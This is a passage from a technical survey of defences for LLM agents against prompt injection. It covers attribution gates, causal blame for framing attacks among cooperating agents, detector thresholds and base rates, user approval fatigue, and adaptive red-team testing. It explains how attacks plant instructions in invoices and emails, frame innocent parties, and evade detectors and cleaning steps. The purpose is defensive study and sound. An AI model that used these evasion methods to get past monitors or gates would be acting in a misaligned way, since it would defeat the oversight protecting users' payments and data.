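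SARA still relies on language models for its judgements, and the tests included no adaptive attack. Other designs do more of the work in ordinary code. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a deterministic monitor to check both the tool's name and the arguments that carry authority. *ARGUS* (2026) requires a complete chain of harmless causes behind every action that changes something.

Some cases remain hard even with a separate check on authority. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the agent finds a new account number there. A real number and an attacker's number would both come from this untrusted file. Agent-Sentry passes such cases to a judge, which checks whether the number appears among ordinary bill details or in a passage that contains instructions.

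On recorded runs, the full system allowed 96.4% of the harmless ones and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It did worse on GitHub and shopping tasks, where legitimate values often come from untrusted text. According to the paper, the judge also won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks real and carries the attacker's account number. Checking authority helps little in that case, because the user authorised payment of whatever bill the file contained.

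### How an innocent party becomes a true cause

An attacker can also exploit the difference between causing harm and being at fault. Du and Chen describe how this can be done in a group of cooperating agents. Suppose a supplier's agent sends an ordinary invoice. A malicious agent in the group follows a rule that if the invoice is present, it orders a transfer to Mallory and cites the invoice as the reason, and otherwise it behaves normally. If investigators delete the invoice and rerun the group, the transfer no longer happens.

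The rerun is accurate, since the transfer would not have happened without the invoice. The supplier did nothing wrong, and nobody forged or deleted a record. A more careful removal test would give the same answer.

A similar trick could work on a single agent if a planted message took effect only when the invoice was also in the record. The transfer would then need both texts, so they would get about the same leave-one-out score. CausalArmor might flag both and stop the transfer, but an investigator with only the scores would have no reason to blame the message more than the invoice.

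Du and Chen also show that the attacker need not take part in the harm. In their simulated factory, a compliant machine plans a route through a corridor while another machine is speeding. The attacker is supposed to send one more vehicle through, which would make a collision inevitable whatever the compliant machine did, but sends a harmless command instead. The collision still happens, but it now depends on the compliant machine's route. The attacker's change did not cause the collision, so tracing the collision's causes would not find the attacker.

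### Grading shared responsibility

To deal with such cases, Du and Chen built Audita, a system that investigates incidents in groups of agents. It grades each cause by how many events the test has to change or hold fixed:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}.$$

Here $X$ is a smallest set of events whose change would have prevented the outcome, and $W$ is the set of other events that the test holds at their actual values. A party's grade is the highest grade among its messages.

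Suppose two agents each order the transfer to Mallory, and either order is enough. Preventing the transfer requires cancelling both orders, so $X$ contains both, $W$ is empty, and each agent gets 1/(2 + 0), or ½. A test that removed one order at a time would give both agents zero.

If the transfer had needed both orders, cancelling either would have prevented it. Each order would then be a complete $X$ by itself, and both agents would get a grade of 1, so the grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1. A program that passes on an order unchanged can also get a 1, so Audita labels it as a conduit.

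The formula builds on Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which sets a party's responsibility at $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action becomes decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one voter could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. Audita's formula also gives 1/6 for the 11–0 vote, because six votes must change to reverse the result.

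$W$ matters when there is a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it. The test holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, so removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole. Her grade is ½ because $X$ and $W$ each contain one event.

Audita usually avoids this step. Before grading, it discards any command whose effect, like that of Billy's throw, never reached the outcome, and the remaining cause gets a grade of 1. Du and Chen prove that, in the kind of incident they simulate, an event gets a positive grade exactly when it passes the NESS test from tort law, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) had already compared the two approaches.

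The formula doesn't solve the framing problem by itself, since the supplier whose invoice triggered the transfer gets a grade of 1. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. They define blame as the responsibility a party should have expected, given what it knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have the same degree of blame, 1/10.

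By this measure, a supplier with no reason to expect a trap would deserve almost no blame. But someone would have to establish what the supplier believed, or should have believed, and the definition deliberately leaves out intentions. Audita instead checks whether each party fulfilled duties set in advance.

### Audita's case for separating cause from fault

Audita starts with signed records. Each message carries its author's signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on and states its intended effect. Recipients sign receipts. At regular intervals, the system publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of all the messages so far, after which nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. The causal analysis uses only messages that pass these checks, and Audita reruns the incident to confirm each cause before reporting it.

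The next premise is that every party has declared duties. A program must be able to check whether a party met each duty using only the party's own messages, any required messages it failed to send, and the information it had received. The payment agent's duty might be to pay only the person the user named. Another agent's claim that the supplier acted improperly would not count as evidence of a breach.

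Audita then reports breach and causation separately, as in negligence law. It finds a party culpable only if that party breached a duty and has a grade above zero. The supplier in the invoice example has a grade of 1 but no breach, so Audita reports it as involved but not culpable. If an agent skipped a required check without affecting the outcome, Audita reports a breach without causation.

Du and Chen prove from these premises that no coalition of malicious insiders can cause a party that kept its duties to be found culpable. The proof is short because the result follows mostly from the definition of culpability, and they describe the theorem as "sound by careful construction". The protection therefore depends on how well the duties are chosen. When they changed the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding on culpability reversed in 69.8% of cases. An attacker who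 finds a harmful action that no duty forbids would escape a finding of culpability.

The last part of the answer is a certificate identifying the framers. It requires a reference policy for each party, stating how that party should have responded to the same information. Audita lists every point where a party's conduct departed from its policy, then looks for the smallest set of departures that made the innocent party's message decisive. In the invoice example, if the malicious agent's rule is replaced with its reference policy, no transfer happens, with or without the invoice. Anyone can check the certificate by rerunning the two versions.

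Audita grades framers with the same formula. A departure that accounts for the framing on its own gets a 1, and two departures that investigators would have to undo together get ½ each. The method also works for the corridor collision because it identifies what made the route decisive, not what caused the crash.

An attacker might try to turn the certificate against someone else, for example by provoking a supervisor into a justified emergency stop that helps the framing succeed. The supervisor may then get a causal grade, but Du and Chen prove that a party can be found culpable of framing only if its own departure also breached a duty.

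### Tests with forged, deleted and arranged evidence

Du and Chen attacked both the records and the conduct behind them in simulated factory incidents.

| Attack | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding forged messages | 450 | The verdict never changed. With an unsigned copy of the record, the analysis blamed an innocent party every time. |
| Deleting messages | 450 | Audita flagged every deletion, and its reported range always included the true grade. |
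| Making an innocent party a true cause | 600 | The innocent party always got a grade of 1 and was never found culpable. |
| Using a harmless departure as a scapegoat | 330 | Audita never convicted the scapegoat and always named the attacker. |

Audita handles deletions by reporting a range of grades. Suppose two agents each sent a sufficient order, and someone then deletes one of the orders. The remaining order may have been the only cause or one of two, so Audita reports a range from ½ to 1. Du and Chen prove that deleting messages can't raise the lower end of the range for a party whose own messages all pass verification. Deletion also can't clear a guilty party unnoticed, because the upper end stays at least as high as the original grade and Audita reports who wrote the missing message. This protection starts only when the system seals the record, so it doesn't cover messages deleted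 before then.

These results are good evidence that the software matches the proofs, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the researchers derived the framing attacks from their own theorems.

Audita also did better than the judge and Shapley values on the failures among agents solving maths problems. Without access to the correct answers, its error in assigning responsibility was 0.159. A version without the duties had an error of 0.408, no better than changing one message at a time. The true grades in this test took duties into account, which favoured a method that did the same. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values did better than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

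### How well the three assumptions hold

Audita assumes that investigators can rerun the incident exactly. This requires fixed model weights, random seeds and tool versions, and the reruns have to happen one at a time because running several together can change how the computer rounds numbers. Most commercial models don't allow this much control. For those, Audita runs the original and altered versions $n$ times each and reports a cause only if the measured drop in risk exceeds the required drop by at least

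$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false report. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the extra margin is 0.30 for 100 runs of each version and 0.09 for 1,000. Finding a cause with a modest effect would therefore take a lot of runs.

Without reruns, Audita loses its advantage. On the stored logs of Who&When, which can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model. Exact analysis also takes longer as the number of possible causes grows, from 0.9 seconds for eight to 62 seconds for fourteen. That delay is acceptable in an investigation but could be a problem for a gate.

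Another assumption is that the record captures all influence between the parties. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita could no longer detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned too much to anyone. An attacker could do more damage by choosing which messages to hide. The payment agent also reads emails and web pages from people who have no signing key. The record may show that the email tool passed on a planted message, but it can't prove that Mallory wrote it. Audita might then correctly find that the agent breached its duty without identifying the attacker.

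The guarantee for innocent parties has one remaining assumption, that nobody steals a signing key. If an attacker stole one, their messages would look like the owner's and the guarantee would fail. Prompt injection has a similar result without theft, because a hijacked agent signs the transfer to Mallory with its own valid key. Audita treats the transfer as the agent's conduct. That is reasonable for finding which component failed, but it does not settle who should pay for the loss.

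### What a record cannot establish

Du and Chen prove that even if all three assumptions hold, there is a limit on what anyone can learn from the record alone. In the earlier example, a false account number is stored under Alice's name. The payment agent looks up the number, as its duties require, and sends the money to that account. Every recorded step complies with the agent's duties, but the payment is wrong.

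No test for breach can both clear every party that followed its duties and flag every party whose wrong output caused harm, because the agent followed its duties and still produced a harmful wrong output. The same conflict arises wherever a party can follow its duties and still make a harmful mistake.

Du and Chen also consider tasks where a party could have given any answer while following its duties. They show that a test for such tasks could catch every harmful error, without accusing anyone whose answer was right, only if it could work out the correct answers from the record. In this example, it would need to work out Alice's real account number. The limit also applies to human investigators. They can still confirm that the agent followed its duties, but to learn that the number was false they would need evidence from outside the record, such as a phone call to Alice.

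## Turning a score into a decision

Suppose the payment agent proposes 10,000 privileged actions in a month, and 10 of them are attacks. Its gate catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate actions. The gate will flag nine or ten attacks and about 500 legitimate actions, so fewer than 2% of the actions it flags will be attacks.

### Base rates

Precision is the share of flags that are right. It depends on how common attacks are as well as on the gate:

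$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of actions that are attacks, TPR the share of attacks that the gate flags, and FPR the share of legitimate actions that it flags. With one attack per 1,000 actions, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% before half the flags were right. AUROC leaves out $\pi$ altogether, so a high AUROC can go with a gate that is nearly always wrong when it raises an alarm.

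Published tests rarely reveal the problem because attacks make up so much of their data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then measured several detectors at lower attack rates, including a simple one with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs were attacks, that detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, its precision was 0.4%.

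Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless run as on the attack rate. At the 2% rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. These detectors review finished runs, so the figures don't apply directly to a gate that checks single actions. But a gate built on attribution also has hard cases, such as a payment to Alice that uses an account number from a tool.

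Low precision can still be acceptable. The gate in the example raises about 53 false flags for every correct one, so acting on its flags is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a wrongful transfer is more than 53 times the harm of a false flag. This is easily true when a false flag wastes two seconds, but it may not be when a false flag leaves a supplier unpaid.

The builder can also check fewer actions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective attack rate among the actions checked. Suppose all 10 attacks are among the 500 transfers to new recipients, and the gate checks only those. It still catches nine or ten attacks but flags only about 25 legitimate transfers, so 28% of its flags are correct. However, it would miss any attack that used a familiar recipient.

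### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false flags but lets more attacks through. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold for CausalArmor's measure on their matched cases, in which the same authorised action takes a needed value from either the user or a tool.

| Threshold and scoring model | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, Llama | 30 of 48 (62.5%) | 36 of 48 (75.0%) |
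| Zero, Gemma | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| No harmless case flagged, Llama | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 (25.0%) |
| No harmless case flagged, Gemma | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

At zero, the gap between the two kinds of action was 12.5 percentage points with Llama (95% interval 4.2 to 20.8) and 18.8 with Gemma (10.4 to 29.2). A gate would probably do better on everyday traffic than on these deliberately difficult cases.

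A small test with no false flags is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. The 48 authorised actions come from only 24 independent cases, and a gate with a true false-positive rate of 12% would produce no false flags in 24 cases about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a builder would need about 3,000 legitimate actions with no flags.

Choosing the threshold on the test data also makes a gate look better, because a real deployment has to choose it in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that its own comparison favours the detectors in this way. The 25.0% and 37.5% above also rely on thresholds chosen on the test data.

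Some detectors have no acceptable threshold. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors that screen text before it reaches a model. They found no threshold that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on harmless prompts about security. Even at the most favourable settings, the detectors wrongly flagged 23% to 28% of these prompts on average. The prompts were a stress test, so these rates don't estimate how often the detectors would wrongly flag ordinary traffic. One detector's tuned threshold also varied from 0.01 to 0.904 between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

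### When a threshold meets new attacks

A threshold that works on one set of attacks can fail on another. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard 2. Each outputs a score $p$ between 0 and 1, which systems tend to treat as the probability of an attack. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then used the same threshold on other kinds of text.

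The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, which are close to what their developers trained them to catch. They missed 69% to 97% of instructions that someone had placed inside an email or table to change the form of a model's output, for example by translating or encoding it. Biswas also measured how confident the detectors were when they missed an attack:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i),$$

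where $M$ is the set of missed attacks. An $S$ of 1 means that the detector rated every missed attack as certainly safe. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

Part of that result follows from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold, so $S$ could not have been lower than 0.97. Biswas therefore checked the scores and found that the missed attacks averaged 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases. The missed attacks also succeeded about as often as the ones the detectors caught. Roughly two in five of all injections succeeded against two small Qwen models, and the detectors missed more than half of the successful ones.

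Calibration is a standard check of the scores, but it can overlook this. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 5% of the inputs it scores at 0.05 are attacks. On harmful instructions in documents, the larger Prompt-Guard model had a low overall calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Rare attacks barely affect the overall figure. If the payment gate scored all 10 of its attacks at zero, they would add at most 10/10,000, or 0.001, to its calibration error.

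A high error on attacks alone does not necessarily mean that a detector is poorly calibrated. A detector that gave each of the 10,000 actions a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, because one in 1,000 is an attack, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.999. Prompt-Guard's large attack-only error shows that it failed to recognise these attacks, which is a different problem from poor calibration. Either problem is a reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety when using the detector as a gate.

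A new threshold can help only if the detector's scores separate attacks from harmless documents well enough. When Biswas reset the thresholds using harmless documents of the new kind, again allowing 1% false positives, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the output-changing instructions. Their AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.62, because the scores of attacks and harmless documents overlapped. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B missed 80.5% with its original threshold, but its AUROC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold could have caught more attacks. All these attacks came from one dataset, and none involved a tool call.

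New tools can also make a threshold unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools a detector had seen in training, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Detectors trained on another benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Meta's AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, its precision there would be about 10% with Llama 3.3 70B and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

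CausalArmor's default threshold of zero isn't fitted to any dataset, which avoids part of this problem. But its scores look more like those of an attack when a tool supplies a value the user could have typed. If users stopped typing account numbers and let the agent look them up, the gate would probably flag more legitimate payments even though the attacks had not changed.

### Using false blame to deny service

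An attacker who can make legitimate payments look suspicious can stop them without stealing anything. Ahad and colleagues tested the monitor AgentWatcher on their 24 cases. When outside text agreed with the user, the monitor flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, the monitor flagged all 24 of each.

Treating contradictory text as a danger sign is reasonable, but someone who wants to stop Alice from being paid might only need to send an email naming another recipient, even if the agent ignores it. In the version tested, a flag cancelled the pending call and deleted earlier tool results, so the agent might have to look up Alice's number again and reread the same email. The test did not continue past the gate, so it doesn't show how often the payment would fail.

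In a separate test on 200 attacked inputs, turning AgentWatcher on cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero, but also cut utility from 60% to 28%. In the AgentDojo tests by AgentWatcher's developers, utility fell by a few percentage points at most. Builders who care about availability should measure utility during attacks, because an average over quiet periods would miss this loss.

### Blocking the action or cleaning the text

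The harm from a false flag depends on what the gate does next. Blocking is the simplest response and needs no further model calls. Cleaning the suspect text and letting the agent try again takes more computation, but a legitimate payment can still go through. Kim and colleagues compared defences that handle suspect text differently. The table shows each defence's utility on AgentDojo tasks without an attack and its running time relative to an undefended agent.

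| Defence | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6%, 1.00 | 89.4%, 1.00 | 92.8%, 1.00 |
| PIGuard: withhold text that a detector flags | 33.0%, 1.22 | 62.9%, 1.15 | 65.0%, 1.06 |
| PromptArmor: screen and clean every tool result | 41.2%, 2.44 | 74.2%, 2.20 | 77.3%, 1.78 |
| CausalArmor: clean only the text it flags | 56.3%, 1.30 | 82.5%, 1.27 | 86.6%, 1.22 |

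All three defences kept the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to about 1% or less. Withholding text was quick but reduced utility by 20 to 28 percentage points. Selective cleaning reduced it by at most 7 points and took much less time than screening everything. Kim and colleagues developed CausalArmor and ran the comparison themselves, so results from another team would be useful.

Cleaning can also cause errors, because a rewrite can remove a fact the agent needs. A stricter CausalArmor always cleans at least as many texts, but Kim and colleagues note that security and utility need not change steadily as a result. The extra rewriting may improve security by removing another planted instruction, or reduce utility by removing Alice's account number.

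### Asking the user

People tend to approve what they are shown, so asking the user may not be the safest option, even though only the user has the authority to decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, and a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

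The testers also became less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic makes the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and the owner of a bank account might be more careful. But *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work, where reviewers' approval rate for code written by GitHub's Copilot agent rose by 9.1 percentage points over time while their scrutiny declined.

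Base rates make this worse. If the payment gate asked the user about all 509 flags, about 500 of the questions would concern legitimate payments. If the user refused wrongful payments at the testers' rate of 13.6%, asking would stop only one or two of the nine or ten attacks the gate had caught.

Uninformative prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, so they seem to object when a question is worth considering. A payment prompt should therefore state the amount, the recipient and whether the account is new.

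Approval prompts should also be rare. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), AgentDojo tasks needed an average of 0.75 prompts each, and simulated approvers let all 97 tasks finish without a false block. Language models acting as approvers wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, or about 2% after accounting for a flaw in the test material. The paper also simulated approval fatigue and found that reducing the number of prompts helps only if the remaining ones are important.

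Builders should be wary of learning permissions from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust. A user who has approved 50 payments may not have agreed to let the next one go through without review.

### Sending the flag to a slower check

A slower second check can remove many false flags without involving the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a fast filter first gives a yes or no. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, reasoning before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second check cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

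If those rates held for the payment agent, the fast filter alone would wrongly flag about 850 of the 10,000 actions, and about 1% of its flags would be correct. Adding the slower check would reduce the wrong flags to about 40 and raise the share of correct flags to 17%, but the system would catch about eight attacks instead of nine. That looks like a good tradeoff for most uses, though the miss rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from 52 cases.

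Anthropic found that in many of the misses, the classifier recognised the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to tidy up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. A payment gate could make the same mistake by treating "deal with this invoice" as consent to pay any account number on it.

Sending only borderline cases to the slower check could save time, but Biswas argues that it would miss the most dangerous attacks, because the detectors in that study scored them close to zero. Attribution scores can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of an instruction planted in two emails, each email scored 0.02 and the user's request scored 0.41, so neither email would count as borderline.

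### Which calls reach the check

A strict check can stop only the calls that reach it. AttriGuard's judge, for example, never receives a call that the replay reproduces exactly. Ahad and colleagues ran authorised and unauthorised actions through the whole process 240 times each.

| What happened | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly and passed without review | 70 of 240 (29.2%) | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |
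| Reached the review | 169 of 240 (70.4%) | 101 of 240 (42.1%) |
| Blocked, of those reviewed | 112 of 169 (66.3%) | 86 of 101 (85.1%) |
| Blocked overall | 113 of 240 (47.1%) | 87 of 240 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter on unauthorised calls, but more than half of them passed without reaching it. Overall, AttriGuard blocked unauthorised calls 10.8 percentage points less often than authorised ones. The 95% interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so the difference could be due to chance, but the test gives no evidence that the whole process favours authorised actions.

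Evaluating only the judge would have led to the opposite conclusion. The weak point was the automatic approval, which works only if calls that survive the rewriting of outside text are safe. The results don't establish why so many unauthorised calls survived.

### What happens after a block

An agent keeps working after a block, so Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard on 14 ordinary tasks and followed each run to its end. They paired each task with outside text that agreed with the user, contradicted the user or did neither, and ran each pairing five times with the defence on and five times with it off, for a total of 420 runs.

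When the text contradicted the user, the unauthorised outcome the researchers tracked occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard (24.3%) and 2 of 70 with it (2.9%), a drop of 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 42.9). This is good evidence that AttriGuard helped on these tasks, although the contradictory text was fixed in advance rather than adapted by an attacker.

The researchers also expected AttriGuard to block more user-authorised outcomes when outside text contradicted the user than when it agreed. Instead, turning on the defence reduced the number of runs that achieved the authorised outcome from 60 to 52 of 70 when the text agreed, and raised it from 38 to 47 of 70 when the text contradicted the user. The two changes differed by 24.3 percentage points in the opposite direction to the prediction (interval 4.3 to 47.1).

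That result doesn't prove that AttriGuard helps users get what they asked for. The rise from 38 to 47 runs is 12.9 percentage points, but its interval extends from a fall of 11.4 points to a rise of 38.6. With text that did neither, the number of runs fell from 41 to 35.

The runs with contradictory text also show why a count of blocks is a poor measure. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those runs the agent then completed the action the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the user lost the authorised outcome in all nine. The payment agent could often still pay Alice after its transfer to Mallory was blocked, but if its transfer to Alice was wrongly blocked, she might never be paid.

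Claude Code returns the reason for a block to the agent, which can then look for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a false positive therefore usually means only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to answer. This limits how long a hijacked agent can keep trying. But an attacker who could provoke three blocks in a row might end an unattended run, or pass the decision to a user who has already clicked through dozens of prompts.

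Retries are safe only if the gate also checks them. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, one kind of intervention caused the next set of tool calls to skip the usual check. Of 168 privileged calls made with the defence on, 18 ran unchecked. Fifteen of these did what the user had authorised, two produced the unauthorised outcome and one did neither. Only two unauthorised outcomes occurred in all the defended runs, so both may have come from unchecked calls.

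A small change to the code restored the check, and the researchers reported the problem to the developers. The researchers found it after the experiment and only in the version they tested, so the figures don't show how often an attacker could exploit it or whether other versions have it.

The benchmark's ordinary measure of success would have missed some of these failures. In 13 of the 420 runs, the task counted as completed although the user did not get the outcome they authorised, and in five the reverse was true. A builder should therefore follow each test payment to the end and check who received the money.

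## Testing the control against an attacker who knows it

In one test with Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, MELON stopped the fixed attack in all 61 cases. He et al. then gave an attacker a description of MELON and up to 200 attempts at each case, and the attacker succeeded in 50 of the 61. Builders need to test against an adaptive attack like this one before they use a score to decide who gets paid.

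### Why fixed attack sets mislead

A fixed attack set consists of texts written without knowledge of the defence under test. Developers know these texts and can keep adjusting their defence until the texts fail.

He et al. suspect that the training data of recent models included the best-known attack wordings. With no defence, Gemini-2.5-Flash followed only 1.5% of attacks that told it to ignore its previous instructions, but 33% of those that posed as a message from the user. If the best-known wordings were in the training data, testing a defence on them overstates its effect, because the model already resisted them.

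Fixed attacks can also rank defences in the wrong order. On the same 61 cases, the fixed attack succeeded 4.9% of the time against PIGuard and never against MELON, so MELON looked better. The adaptive attack succeeded 52.5% of the time against PIGuard and 82.0% against MELON.

AmI, an interpretability-based detector from 2018, looked for manipulated face images by checking the neurons linked to facial features. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini showed that an attacker who took the detector into account could get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypassed recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

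Fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't broken anything, because they are cheap and give comparable results each time.

### The test procedure

The builder should first fix the threat model and freeze the system, including its models, prompts, threshold and response to a flag, then measure security, utility and running time on that version. He et al. ran AttriGuard's adaptive test at its strictest rewriting setting but measured its main utility results at a milder one. The difference in utility is probably small, since the stricter setting lowered it by about three percentage points in a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini. Even so, nobody has shown that one version of AttriGuard achieves both the published security and utility figures.

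The tester next attacks each component separately. For the payment agent, the tester could try to lower the planted message's score, get a yes from the judge, write an order that survives cleaning, or find a call that skips the check. Showing the attacker each component's output reveals weak points sooner, even if a real attacker would never see that output. In AttriGuard's test, some attack texts told the rewriting model to leave them unchanged. None of these attempts worked, which He and colleagues attribute to that model's short input and specialised instructions.

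Multiplying the pass rates of the separate checks gives the pass rate of the whole gate only if the checks fail independently, and an attacker will look for texts that get past both. Suppose 20% of attack texts get past the score and 20% get past the judge. Multiplying gives 4%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if no text passes both, to 20%, if the same texts pass both.

The tester therefore has to attack the whole path, from the arrival of an email to the movement of money. The attacker should use the joint objective from the threat model, trying to cause the harmful action and get an innocent score at the same time. The attacker should also be free to reword the entire message, repeat it, split it up or move it. The goals should include changing the recipient of a payment the user requested, since many gates catch an attack more easily when it adds an unrelated task. Separate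 runs should try to make the control assign false blame.

The tester sets the query budget before the attack begins. One query should mean one complete run of the agent with one candidate text. In He and colleagues' test, software kept a varied collection of attack texts, a language model rewrote the promising ones, and each new text got a score from a full run of the defended agent. The language model also received a description of the defence and a summary of what it had blocked. The tester should report the success rate at several budgets. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure is only a minimum.

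The report should count the final outcomes that the threat model lists as successful attacks. Benchmarks can define success differently. On Agent Security Bench, AttriGuard cut a fixed attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 94.3% to only 38.5%. As He and colleagues explain, the benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user requested it.

Each attack success rate also needs a confidence interval. AttriGuard's adaptive attack success rate of 6.6% on Gemini is 4 cases out of 61, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 16%. PromptArmor, the next best defence in that test, let through 18 of the 61, with an interval of about 19% to 43%. This is good evidence that AttriGuard did better, but its own rate is uncertain. The calculation assumes that the 61 cases are independent. Benchmark cases often share a user task or an attacker's goal, and the intervals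 should then be wider.

### What the developers' own tests found

Besides AttriGuard, three defences with published adaptive tests use attention. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces a bad answer back to the texts that caused it. It scores each text by its five most attended tokens and averages the scores over random subsets of the context. It works after the answer has been produced, so it is more useful for investigating attacks than for blocking them.

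*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cleans text before the main model reads it. It tells another model to follow any instructions in the text, then deletes the passages that this model attends to most. *BASIS* uses two small classifiers trained on attention. One estimates whether an injection is present, the other estimates whether the model will follow it, and the system rejects an input only if both flag it.

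For contrast, the table also includes two tests that were not adaptive, one of AgentWatcher and one of PromptLocate. AgentWatcher has a judge read the most attended passages, and PromptLocate uses an injection detector to find and remove planted instructions.

| Defence | Attacker's access | Objective | Budget | Attack result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Description of the defence, the user's task and what was blocked; no model internals | Harmful action that passes the gate | 61 cases, 200 full runs each; 500 in a further test on Gemini | 6.6% success on Gemini 2.5, against 29.5% to 82.0% for three other defences; 9.8% on Llama 3.3 | The milder setting used for the main utility results |
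| AttnTrace | Full access to the model and context | Wrong answer with low average attention on the planted text | 50 questions, up to 10,000 search steps | AttnTrace identified the planted text in every successful attack | Lowering the five-token score that AttnTrace uses; rewriting the whole text |
| PISanitizer | Full access to the model and context | Attacker's answer with low attention during cleaning | 500 search steps, plus four hand-designed strategies | 0% to 4% success | Longer searches; adaptive attacks on agents |
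| BASIS | Full access, including the classifiers' scores | Obedience with a low score from one classifier | 50 attacks for each search method and target | 0% to 24% success | Other tasks, models and prompts; tool calls |
| AgentWatcher | None to the defence; fixed AgentDojo texts | Harmful action | No search | 0% and 1% success | Text designed to pass both the attention step and the judge |
| PromptLocate | Full access to the main model | Attacker's answer, ignoring the defence | Search against the main model only | 0% to 7% success on six datasets | A search against its detector |

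The six defences can't be ranked by these percentages because the attackers had such different powers. AttriGuard's attacker could write any text but could learn only from complete runs. The attackers of AttnTrace and PISanitizer could use the model's gradients, but their searches changed only 20 to 50 tokens attached to a fixed instruction. None of the four adaptive tests included an attacker who tried to get the wrong text blamed.

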